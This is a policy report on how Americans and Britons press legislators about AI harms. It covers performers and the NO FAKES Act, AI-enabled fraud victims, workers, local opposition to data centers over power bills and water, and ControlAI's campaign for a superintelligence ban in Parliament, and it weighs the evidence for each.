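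Some musicians met legislators in person. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act passes Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the academy, which awards the Grammys, gave an award to two of the bill's lead sponsors. The next day, its leaders and a group of Grammy winners and nominees met 40 members of Congress, including members of the committee that would vote on the bill. Those meetings would add at most 40 entries to the offices' records of contact, but a legislator is far more likely to remember meeting a famous singer than to remember one signature among 16,000.

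It is unclear how many of the 16,000 signers are performers. Fuster describes them as members of the union. Freiberger does the same in the headline *16,000 SAG-AFTRA Members Demand Congress Crack Down on AI Fakes*, but then reports that students, parents and other people outside the union also signed. If every signer were a member, about one member in ten would have signed, a high rate. If many were not, the letter is weaker evidence of performers' views and stronger evidence that fear of deepfakes is widespread.

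The union has a good reason to recruit outsiders. In its appeal, it warns that deepfakes can ruin anyone's life, citing a high school student as an example, and Freiberger mentions cloned voices in scam calls. A grandmother who signs because she fears a fake call from her grandson joins a performers' campaign. The bill might help to get a fake video of her taken down, but it would be much less useful against an anonymous caller who has already spent her savings.

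#### Allies and opponents

The NO FAKES Act has supporters far beyond Hollywood. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), names the AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, the American Medical Association, and groups that campaign against sexual abuse. Representative Salazar's office adds OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok, IBM and Disney.

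AI companies can support the NO FAKES Act more easily than compulsory licenses for training data. The bill gives an actor a right over her face and voice, but it gives nothing to an illustrator whose portfolio was used to train an image generator. Constituents who write about "AI and artists" may therefore be asking for either of two quite different laws, and a reply that mentions only NO FAKES will disappoint anyone who wrote about training.

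Opponents are organized too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, asked its supporters to tell Congress to reject the bill. Writing for the foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Freiberger reports that Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, also fears that the current draft could suppress satire and other protected speech.

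People who fear deepfakes could write to legislators for or against a deepfake bill. Someone might dread a fake pornographic video of herself and still oppose the bill because she thinks platforms would respond by deleting parody. If an office records 30 letters for the bill and 12 against, it has counted the writers' views on one proposed remedy, and the 12 opponents may also be worried about deepfakes.

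The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Blackburn's bill on June 18. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). When a senator tries to pass a bill by unanimous consent, one objection is enough to stop it. A campaign can therefore win over a whole committee and still fail because of one senator who doesn't represent most of its supporters.

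### Fraud victims

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025. That was about 2% of the 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, a total given in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average reported loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints, though a few very large losses could account for much of that difference.

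iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the $893 million in AI-related losses. A bogus video of a celebrity recommending a cryptocurrency may be more typical of the large losses than a fake call from a relative, which is the best-known AI scam. KTVU reports that scammers also fake videos of victims' loved ones.

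Scammers can impersonate people without AI. IC3 puts 2025 losses from people posing as government officials at $797.9 million. That figure overlaps with the AI total by an unknown amount, so the two can't simply be added together, and the full $797.9 million can't be described as AI fraud.

The true losses are probably higher. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that all online scams and crimes cost Americans about seven times what victims reported, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to every kind of fraud. That is a reasonable rough guess, but victims of AI fraud may be more or less likely than others to report it.

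#### Why victims may not write about policy

A person who has just lost $40,000 to a scam needs help more urgently than a new law. After calling her bank, she may file a police report or a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), but neither results in a letter to Congress. She may be too embarrassed to tell anyone else, and later she may not know of a bill to support.

If a scam victim contacts her representative, she will probably ask for help with a problem. Roll Call's *Casework strained to a breaking point, report says* explains that people turn to congressional offices when they can't get through to a federal agency about Social Security or other benefits. The victim might need help because a criminal has redirected her benefit payments, or because months have passed since she reported the crime. Her caseworker would have no particular reason to ask for her opinion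 on AI.

It's uncertain how many victims ask congressional offices for help. The POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit led by former congressional staff, asked offices about casework in 2024. House offices reported averages of 10 to 51 new cases a week, and Senate offices 40 to 325, but the figures aren't broken down by subject. The examples in Roll Call's article concern veterans' health care and a shortage of infant formula.

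A rough calculation suggests that AI fraud would be hard to notice in any single office. AI-related complaints to the FBI average about 51 per House district a year. If one victim in ten asked their representative for help, each office would open about five such cases a year, compared with at least 500 cases of other kinds. Across the House, that would add up to about 2,000 AI fraud cases, enough to look like a pattern. POPVOX recommends completing CaseCompass, a tool that would let House offices pool anonymous data on their cases.

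#### Groups for older people

Older people have lost the most money. AARP, the largest American organization for people over 50, reports that those aged 60 and older lost $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024. HSToday gives the same total but an increase of 37%. The FBI's figure for 2024 was just under $5 billion, which supports AARP's percentage. HSToday may have confused the increase with older people's share of all losses, which was also about 37%. These figures cover all internet crime, whether or not it involved AI.

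AARP, which has roughly 38 million members, advocates for fraud victims. It publishes warnings about scams, runs a telephone helpline, and has lobbied state legislatures to regulate cryptocurrency kiosks, the machines where scammers often tell victims to deposit cash.

A limit on how much cash people can put into a kiosk could protect those fooled by a cloned voice as well as those fooled by an ordinary text message. Letters supporting the limit might not mention AI, so an office that searches its mail for "AI" could receive hundreds of them and still miss support for one of the more practical responses to AI fraud.

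### Workers

Far more people worry about jobs than could belong to a performers' union. In the Gallup survey described earlier, 27% of workers feared that technology could make their own jobs obsolete. About 160 million Americans work, so that is more than 40 million people, not counting students or parents who worry about their children's careers.

It is much less clear how many people have already lost work to AI. In July 2026 Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, told a Senate subcommittee that early evidence didn't yet show broad job losses from AI. She said the figures for young workers in exposed fields fit slower hiring better than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative models came out. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports her testimony and that of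 three other experts, who also largely played down mass unemployment.

Slower hiring is particularly hard to organize around because the people who would have been hired don't know who they are. Workers laid off together know one another, may have a union and can name the employer and the date. A graduate who has had no replies to 80 applications may blame AI, her degree or herself, and she has no former colleagues to join her in writing to a legislator.

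#### What unions ask for

Unions make AI demands that are specific to their members' work. In California, the Teamsters campaigned to require a human safety operator in heavy self-driving trucks. The legislature passed bills requiring this in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The state's labor federation then backed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software when they discipline or fire people. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

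A truck driver can support the first bill in one sentence because it has a number, a clear purpose and an obvious connection to his job, so it suits a form message well. A bookkeeper who fears AI has no equivalent bill. She might want retraining, a tax on automation or a guarantee that she can work until she retires, and other bookkeepers might want something else.

Unions can also win limits on the use of AI without involving a legislator, as Hollywood's writers and actors did by striking and negotiating with studios. But only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, so most people who fear for their jobs have no contract that covers AI and no organizer to send them a letter to sign.

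The AFL-CIO supports the NO FAKES Act, a narrow demand for a federation whose members include nurses, electricians and teachers as well as performers. Legislators can infer from the endorsement that the federation's leaders support the bill, but not how many of its nurses, for example, have heard of it or worry about digital replicas.

#### The senators who asked for better data

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, used the July hearing to promote their AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Banks had introduced the previous December. The bill would add federal survey questions about how people use AI at work and which occupations it affects most. It would also let the Labor Department hire AI experts. The department would have to set up a research hub, track how workers move between affected jobs and develop ways to measure which tasks companies could automate.

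One provision would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. This could affect constituent contact as well as statistics, since workers who knew they had lost their jobs to AI could say so in a letter and find others in the same position. The requirement would not help people whom companies never hired. Employers might also avoid blaming AI if they expected bad publicity, or blame it to avoid admitting that business was poor.

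The witnesses wanted more detailed data. Palagashvili suggested linking companies' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and adding occupations to the wage records that employers already file. Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for common definitions, because surveys can't be compared without them. These are sensible requests, but workers who fear for their jobs seem unlikely to write to legislators about them in large numbers.

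The hearing also offers little evidence about what legislators hear from constituents. Banks and Hickenlooper spoke about gaps in statistics and about training, and Roll Call's account includes no constituent letters or conversations. None of the four witnesses it quotes represented a union. The two senators may well hear about AI and jobs in Indiana and Colorado, but their bill could just as easily have come from economists and employers.

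If a legislator says that worried workers approach her everywhere, the claim still needs some supporting evidence. People remember vivid conversations better than routine ones, and a politician who has just introduced a bill on AI will attract people who want to discuss it. A staff member could record how many people attended each town hall, how many raised AI, and whether they raised it before she did.

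### Whether small, organized groups send more mail

The table converts the American figures into averages for the 435 House districts. The hypothesis is hard to test because only the first row counts messages of any kind to Congress.

| What was counted | National total | Average per district |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on SAG-AFTRA's letter | 16,000 | 37 |
| FBI complaints involving AI, 2025 | 22,364 | 51 |
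| All FBI internet crime complaints, 2025 | 1,008,597 | 2,319 |
| Workers who fear technology could make their jobs obsolete | About 43 million | About 99,000 |

Performers can produce a large response for their numbers, but a much larger group can send more messages even if almost all its members stay silent. If one in 2,700 of the workers in the last row wrote to Congress, they would send as many messages as SAG-AFTRA collected signatures, though writing a letter takes more effort than signing. Without a count of letters about jobs, we can't tell which group sends more.

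The signatures are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Many performers live around Los Angeles and New York, so a legislator's office in Hollywood could hear from hundreds of them. An office in rural Nebraska might hear from none, and its only letters about AI might be three from truck drivers.

The 11,520 responses to Britain's consultation are weak evidence that organized creative workers contact legislators more than people worried about scams or jobs do. The government asked about copyright and proposed an unpopular change to the law, but it didn't ask about voice-cloning scams. A fair comparison would require similar consultations on all three harms, each with an unpopular proposal.

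Technology companies are a clear counterexample in the same consultation. AI developers are a small, well-organized group that specifically wants freedom to use data, yet they and their allies sent far fewer responses than creative workers did. They had much less need to write, because ministers invited industry representatives to meetings and working groups. Small groups with good access may write very little. The hypothesis works better for groups that are small enough to organize but large enough, or excluded enough, to need a public campaign.

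AARP is a counterexample because it is both very large and organized. Olson argued that large organizations often attract members with private benefits, such as discounts, and can then use their fees to lobby. People may join for cheaper insurance and later be asked to write to legislators about scams. So the size of the affected group matters less than whether an organization can already email the people in it.

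A specific demand helps too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of good organization, because organizers usually write the demand. People responded at a higher rate in Britain than in the United States, and California's legislature has passed bills that protect a named occupation. Both are weak evidence that a definite proposal prompts people to act, and neither measures mail to legislators.

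An office could test the hypothesis better with its own records by counting individual letters, form messages, calls and casework separately for all three harms over several months, including requests that never mention AI. If messages about jobs rose sharply when a union sent out a template and fell again when it stopped, while polls showed no change in local workers' fears, organization would be the likely cause. If, even in quiet months, unprompted letters from worried workers outnumbered everything performers sent, the hypothesis would be wrong for that district.

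## Data centers, power bills and local opposition

People who oppose a data center live near one another, so they can find each other without a union. The developer usually needs permission from a county or township, so residents learn the date of a hearing and can speak directly to the people who will vote. Fraud victims and laid-off bookkeepers have no equivalent local vote. If the project raises electricity prices, residents also see the increase in their monthly bills.

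Congress often hears about a data center last, because those local votes come first and state regulators decide most of what households pay for power. A project that draws 300 opponents to a township meeting may therefore bring only ten letters to a congressional office.

### How a data center can raise other people's bills

American data centers used about 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to a Senate resolution reproduced by congress.wiki (2026). That was a little over 4% of the national total. When a utility needs new lines and substations for a data center, it pays for them up front, then recovers the money, plus a profit, through rates that regulators approve. The effect on other customers' bills depends on how regulators divide the cost and how much power the data center actually buys.

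Suppose a utility's grid costs $600 million a year and its customers use 20 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. If everyone pays the same rate, the grid costs them 3 cents per kWh, or $300 a year for a household that uses 10,000 kWh. A proposed data center would use another 5 billion kWh a year and require upgrades that cost $200 million a year.

| Scenario | Yearly grid cost ÷ use | Cents per kWh | Change in household's yearly bill |
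|---|---|---|---|
| All customers share the upgrades | $800 million ÷ 25 billion | 3.2 | +$20 |
| The same, but the upgrades cost only $100 million | $700 million ÷ 25 billion | 2.8 | −$20 |
| All customers share, but the data center uses only 1 billion kWh | $800 million ÷ 21 billion | 3.8 | +$81 |
| The data center pays for all its upgrades | $600 million ÷ 20 billion | 3.0 | None |

A data center can lower bills if the grid upgrades it needs are cheap, because it also helps pay for the existing grid. Households do worst when the utility builds for a data center that never uses the power. Georgia Recorder (2026) reports that Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican state senator in Georgia, raised this danger in March. The example also leaves out the price of the electricity itself. A data center adds to demand, which can raise that price where supply is tight, even if the company has paid for its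 own lines.

Virginia has had large numbers of data centers for longer than any other state. HSToday's *Northern Virginia's Data Center Alley Processes 70% of Global Internet Traffic* reports that the state's energy prices closely followed the national average from 2000 to 2023, but predicts that data centers will push electricity costs up from now on. In 2024, the Virginia legislature's research staff similarly found that data centers had been paying their share, but estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040. Virginia's past bills therefore offer households little reassurance, because the data centers now planned are far larger.

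An Ohio bill to regulate data centers and protect customers stalled in June after the state's manufacturers opposed the special rate it would have created. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association warned in *Rushed HB 646 is ‘Opposite of Customer Protection’* (2026) that this rate could shift costs to other customers in the long term.

### Water

Servers give off heat, and many data centers remove it by evaporating water. Others circulate water in a sealed loop, which uses much less water but often more electricity. Water use therefore varies greatly between buildings. The Virginia researchers found that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more.

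People disagree about how to count a data center's water use. A company may report only the water used on its site, while its critics add the water that power plants use to generate its electricity. Yearly totals can also hide a problem, because evaporative cooling needs the most water on hot days, when a town's supply may be lowest. A company could therefore be right that its yearly use is modest, and a resident could still be right to fear for her well. The most useful number for an official is the site's expected peak daily water use, compared with what the local supply can spare.

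### How opposition grew in 2026

In October, ABC News found that 66% of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States and 72% opposed building one in their own community. That gap is small but probably real, since its margin of error would be about four points even if each question went to only half the sample. Only 30% supported new data centers nationally, which suggests that most local opponents don't simply want them built somewhere else. Local opposition included 81% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 58% of Republicans, and was higher in rural areas (78%) than in cities (69%).

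Gallup had asked a similar question in March. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. The two polls suggest that opinion barely changed in seven months.

Pollsters who repeated their own questions found large increases in opposition, and their results are the better guide to the trend. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that local opposition rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a rise from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* puts opposition at 63% of voters in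 July, up 21 points.

Wording probably explains why Gallup's figure was already so high. Gallup found 71% opposed at almost the same time as Annenberg found 49%. But Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and about 30% did. Gallup's question also mentioned AI. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) didn't mention AI and told voters that data centers power the high-speed internet used for remote work, telehealth and streaming. Its poll found that 49% favored a data center in their community and 40% opposed it.

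### A local fight in Ypsilanti, Michigan

The University of Michigan plans to build a data center in Ypsilanti with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which would use it for nuclear weapons research. In These Times' *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI* tells the story from the opponents' side, since one of its two authors is fighting the project. Residents had been objecting for about two years when these events took place:

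- In September 2025 the university held an open house about the project. Six protesters, one of them dressed as a robot, received bans from campus.
- On August 8, 2026, more than 100 people rallied at the park where the university wanted to build.
- On August 18 the township's board voted unanimously for a six-month moratorium on large electrical expansions. The local water board said it would not supply data centers for up to a year.
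- In early September the city council gave preliminary approval to a 60-day moratorium of its own. The university confirmed that it would build in the park anyway.

The opponents won every local vote but didn't stop the project. The township aimed its moratorium at electrical equipment, presumably because it had little control over what a state university builds. At the rally, residents asked members of Congress to support local governments against larger institutions.

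The crowd alone is weak evidence of what Ypsilanti residents think, since only about one in 700 of the 75,000 or so people in the city and township attended. National polls also show opposition, with Boudreau reporting that 62% of Midwesterners opposed a local data center. But this project isn't typical, since few data centers raise fears about nuclear weapons among their neighbors.

Opponents elsewhere have had more success. Public opposition has stalled or blocked projects worth more than $100 billion, according to the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia. In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (2026), Clark and Halsey write that developers and landowners sometimes sue after losing. They consider old power grids and slow connections a far greater risk to the industry than local opposition.

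### The Ratepayer Protection Act

Congress's main response was the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill that would require states to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, as in the last scenario in the table. States would have a year to begin their review and two years to finish it, but they could reject the standard.

The House passed the bill by 417 to 3 on September 16. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) notes that both lead sponsors, Republican Gabe Evans of Colorado and Democrat Kathy Castor of Florida, were in competitive races. The Republican chairman of the committee that approved the bill said many members had heard from constituents worried about energy costs. It also helped that the committee had limited the bill to data centers, after which the steel industry dropped its objections.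 The data center industry opposed late changes, according to Davidson's *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026).

In the Senate, a Democrat blocked the bill on September 17. A second attempt on September 30 won 57 of the 60 votes it needed. All 53 Republicans and four Democrats voted for it, going by the party totals in KSL's *Senate blocks bill to address data center costs*. Democrats wanted a rival bill, the GRID Savings Act, which would require large data centers to pay. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, called the Republican-backed bill "toothless". John Thune, the Republican leader, replied that Democrats were denying his party a win before an election, as Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) reports.

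Both leaders had a point. It is hard to believe that Senate Democrats thought the bill harmful when nearly every House Democrat had voted for it. But the bill would have changed little. Analysts quoted in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) said it would "largely reinforce" special rates that states were already adopting. It was also easy to support because it only required states to consider a policy, so its 417 votes are a poor measure of how far the House would go against the industry.

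### The midterms and the call for a moratorium

The Senate sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was running against former senator Sherrod Brown, who attacked Husted's past support for data centers. Goddard (2026), in *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill*, quotes Punchbowl News calling this the "defining issue" of the race.

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* says opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the elections, but a poll of opinions about data centers can't establish that. In September only 16% of Americans told Navigator that AI should be a priority for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December, while 60% named inflation and the cost of living. Some candidates could still have lost votes over data centers because of electricity prices, which most voters would call a cost-of-living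 issue. Because majorities of both parties' supporters opposed local data centers, the issue probably mattered most where one candidate had a record of supporting them.

Two weeks after the election, on November 17, a group of House Democrats and members-elect called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers. They spoke at a press conference hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee that handles energy, had already called for a moratorium in June. E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump* noted that he would take over the committee if his party won the House.

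The moratorium bill, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would last until "legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The condition for lifting the moratorium concerns AI, but Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine cited energy prices, the grid, air and water when she argued for the bill at the press conference. President Trump strongly supports data centers, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

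### The building, the bill or AI itself

When Navigator asked about concerns about data centers, 44% chose energy use and higher utility costs, 38% scarce water, 29% less reliable electricity, and 24% secrecy or a lack of say for residents. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the drain on resources and 18% named water (Draeger, 2026, *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*).

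Some Georgians may object to paying for data centers but not to having them built. When Hufstetler tried to stop the utility from passing data center costs to households, he said 80% of Georgians wanted that protection. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports that 47% opposed data center construction. If Hufstetler's figure is roughly right, about a third of Georgians would accept data centers or have no firm view of them, as long as households didn't pay for them.

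Other evidence suggests that bills matter less than people say. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) describes a Harvard survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025. People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That gap fell by about half once the researchers accounted for views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. But asking whether a data center would make life worse is close to asking whether someone wants it there, so a strong link was almost guaranteed. The link also doesn't show whether people were thinking of noise, traffic or an ugly view.

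The best evidence that people object to AI itself is an experiment by the National Security Institute, which randomly assigned people to consider a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. People weighed the pros and cons of the other three, but judged data centers by what they thought of the AI industry. This fits Gallup's March poll, in which 71% opposed a local AI data center and 53% opposed a local nuclear plant (Gioino 2026, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*). That gap is hard to explain by noise or traffic.

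The Annenberg results, however, suggest that opposition to local data centers doesn't mainly reflect views of AI. That opposition rose by 12 points in about four months, while views of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same. Only 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54% of nonusers, yet 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center, close to the 64% of nonusers.

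These findings are compatible if people distinguish AI from the companies that sell it. Someone can use a chatbot every day and still resent a rich company that comes to town with lawyers and a confidentiality agreement. Opinion may also have changed over time. In the Harvard survey, data centers scored 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 was neutral, between petrochemical plants (0.37) and car factories (0.57), so people still seemed to see them as ordinary industry. The Virginia experiment came at least seven months later, after much campaigning.

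### The case for building

Supporters argue that data centers help the economy. In the Harvard survey, nearly two-thirds of people expected a data center to create long-term jobs, and about as many expected it to boost growth. Trump has said that communities that block data centers are choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). He and Evans also argue that the United States needs data centers to compete with China.

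The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* blames the opposition on misinformation and points to Loudoun County, Virginia, which is very wealthy and has many data centers. But Loudoun was already a prosperous suburb of Washington, so its wealth is weak evidence of what a data center would do for a poor rural county. Data centers can bring in a lot of tax revenue, but a finished one usually employs far fewer people than a factory of the same size.

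Each argument addresses only some opponents' concerns. A company that pays for its own grid upgrades addresses much of the worry about bills. Clean power might win over others. Voters favored data centers that run on it by 25 points early this year, according to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), though the group campaigns for clean energy and opposition has grown since. Neither offer would satisfy someone who thinks companies should stop building more powerful AI, and that person may see competition with China as another reason to worry. If a resident writes only "no data center here", the office will have to ask why before it can send a useful reply.

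## Campaigns that ask legislators to act on extinction risk

People who fear human extinction from AI don't have a hearing to attend or a power bill to point to, as opponents of a data center do. Their campaigns therefore have to explain the danger to legislators and propose something legislators can do about it. Most of these campaigns call for governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The best-documented campaign is in Britain, run by ControlAI, which had no contacts in Parliament when it started in late 2024.

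### From a cold email to a public signature

ControlAI's method is simple enough for other groups to copy. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes how she used it as a policy adviser there:

1. Staff email legislators they have never met, including those with no known interest in AI, and keep writing until they get an answer.
2. They offer a 45-minute briefing.
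3. At the briefing, they ask the legislator to support a written statement publicly and to suggest a colleague who might also want to meet.

Alongside this, an online tool helps residents write to their own representatives.

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the legislators she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". She shows legislators the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 and lets them read the list of signers. If she opened by saying that AI could kill everyone, she would have to prove it to people who don't know her. Some legislators suspect that company heads are exaggerating the danger to attract investors. She replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares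 to do the same.

She also brings newspaper articles and the results of a poll that ControlAI conducted with YouGov, since legislators pay more attention to subjects their constituents care about. In the poll, 87% of Britons supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 79% supported creating an AI regulator. Someone who worries only about scams could agree with both, so the poll is weak evidence that constituents fear extinction. But a legislator who sees it during a briefing on extinction could easily conclude that they do.

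García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives the full text of the statement that legislators sign. The statement's first sentence reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. Signatories then state that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful AI. The statement includes no estimate of how likely extinction is and no request for a ban. A legislator who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it in good conscience, because the first sentence only reports other people's views. Even so, staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) warned ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

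PauseAI, the group behind the November rally in London, trains residents to meet legislators themselves. Its *US Lobbying Guide* advises them to allow four to six weeks to get an appointment, usually with staff, and plan for about half an hour. The sample agenda has five minutes for introductions, ten for the problem and a personal story, five for a specific request and ten for questions about the legislator's own priorities. The guide recommends sending a thank-you email straight after the meeting, writing again after two weeks and seeking another meeting after a month or more.

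The guide also advises visitors to connect AI with whatever the legislator already works on. A member who cares about labor might hear mostly about lost jobs from someone who worries most about extinction. This is ordinary lobbying, but it makes it harder for legislators to tell what visitors themselves worry about. García Martínez warns against changing the message to please the listener, partly because legislators will notice the inconsistency.

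The guide's sample speech mentions "growing constituent concern" that AI could be used to make pathogens or hack nuclear launch systems. A staff member who hears this from a visitor should ask what the claim is based on, because the visitor may just be following the guide.

### ControlAI's record in Britain

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 legislators. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three agreed to support the statement. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them only to staff, and the statement had more than 100 supporters. Andrea (2026), summarizing ControlAI's report on its results up to January, puts the sign-up rate at about half.

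If both rates are running totals, the improvement was larger than it looks. The number of supporters would have risen from about 23 (a third of the first 70) to 70 (half of 140), so the second 70 briefings would have brought in about 47, or two in three. However, some of these 47 may have attended early briefings and taken months to decide.

Introductions from supporters could have raised the rate even if ControlAI's arguments became no more persuasive. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, because each took a risk that few colleagues had taken. Growth was steady until the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, who then began introducing other legislators to it. Someone who accepts a meeting on a friend's recommendation is probably easier to persuade than someone who answers a cold email.

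Supporters of the statement also began to act in Parliament:

- In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that covered superintelligence, one of them on an international moratorium.
- On March 18 a group of MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency.
- On September 8 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and commit the government to seeking a global ban.

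Sobel was also behind the March amendment. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the group worked on it with him, and ControlAI also drafted the September bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel writes in PoliticsHome that he is one of more than 125 legislators who support the group's call for regulation. The campaign's most concrete results therefore depend heavily on one MP. However, eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

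The letter to Burnham is better evidence of support for a ban than the campaign statement, which asked only for regulation. In May, 93 of the statement's 125 supporters sat in the Commons or the Lords. If the letter's signatories came mainly from these 93, most of the 93 were willing to support a ban.

The UK government has not backed a ban on superintelligent AI. Law firm Pinsent Masons notes that bills like Sobel's very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers left room for narrower measures on national security. Ministers' earlier answers were also cautious. They began a written answer on November 12 by saying that there is "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that its possible development must be taken seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Three weeks later,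 a minister opened another answer, on a second Parallel Parliament page, with the same sentence.

### How much credit the campaign deserves

The most detailed assessment of ControlAI's British campaign appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They are not independent of ControlAI, because both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this and invite criticism.

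The main figure for ControlAI is 125 supporters in 16 months, or about 94 a year. That is about twice the rate of Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, which gained the support of 246 legislators in about five and a half years. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures, and nearly half of the remaining 93 are in the House of Lords. Counting only MPs changes the comparison.

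| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | About 47 | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | About 12 months | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

By this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. The 16 months also start in December 2024, whereas García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from then would lower ControlAI's rate to about 28 MPs a year.

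The better argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new to Parliament. Zero Hour started after Parliament had adopted a net-zero emissions target, and the People's Pledge started when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The signatures also meant different things, since MPs who supported the Big Ask mostly added their names to a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. ControlAI's total of about 47 MPs is a lot for three advisers working on an unfamiliar subject, but it is still only 7% of the House of Commons.

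lgonza and the co-author put the sign-up rate at 48.5%, leaving out legislators who signed without a meeting or before one began. They report more than 160 meetings. Even if each of 160 meetings was with a different legislator who had not yet signed, that rate gives only about 78 supporters, so around 47 of the 125 must have signed some other way. The briefings may have won over many of these people indirectly, through colleagues, but the sign-up rate doesn't measure that. It also covers only legislators who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who never replied.

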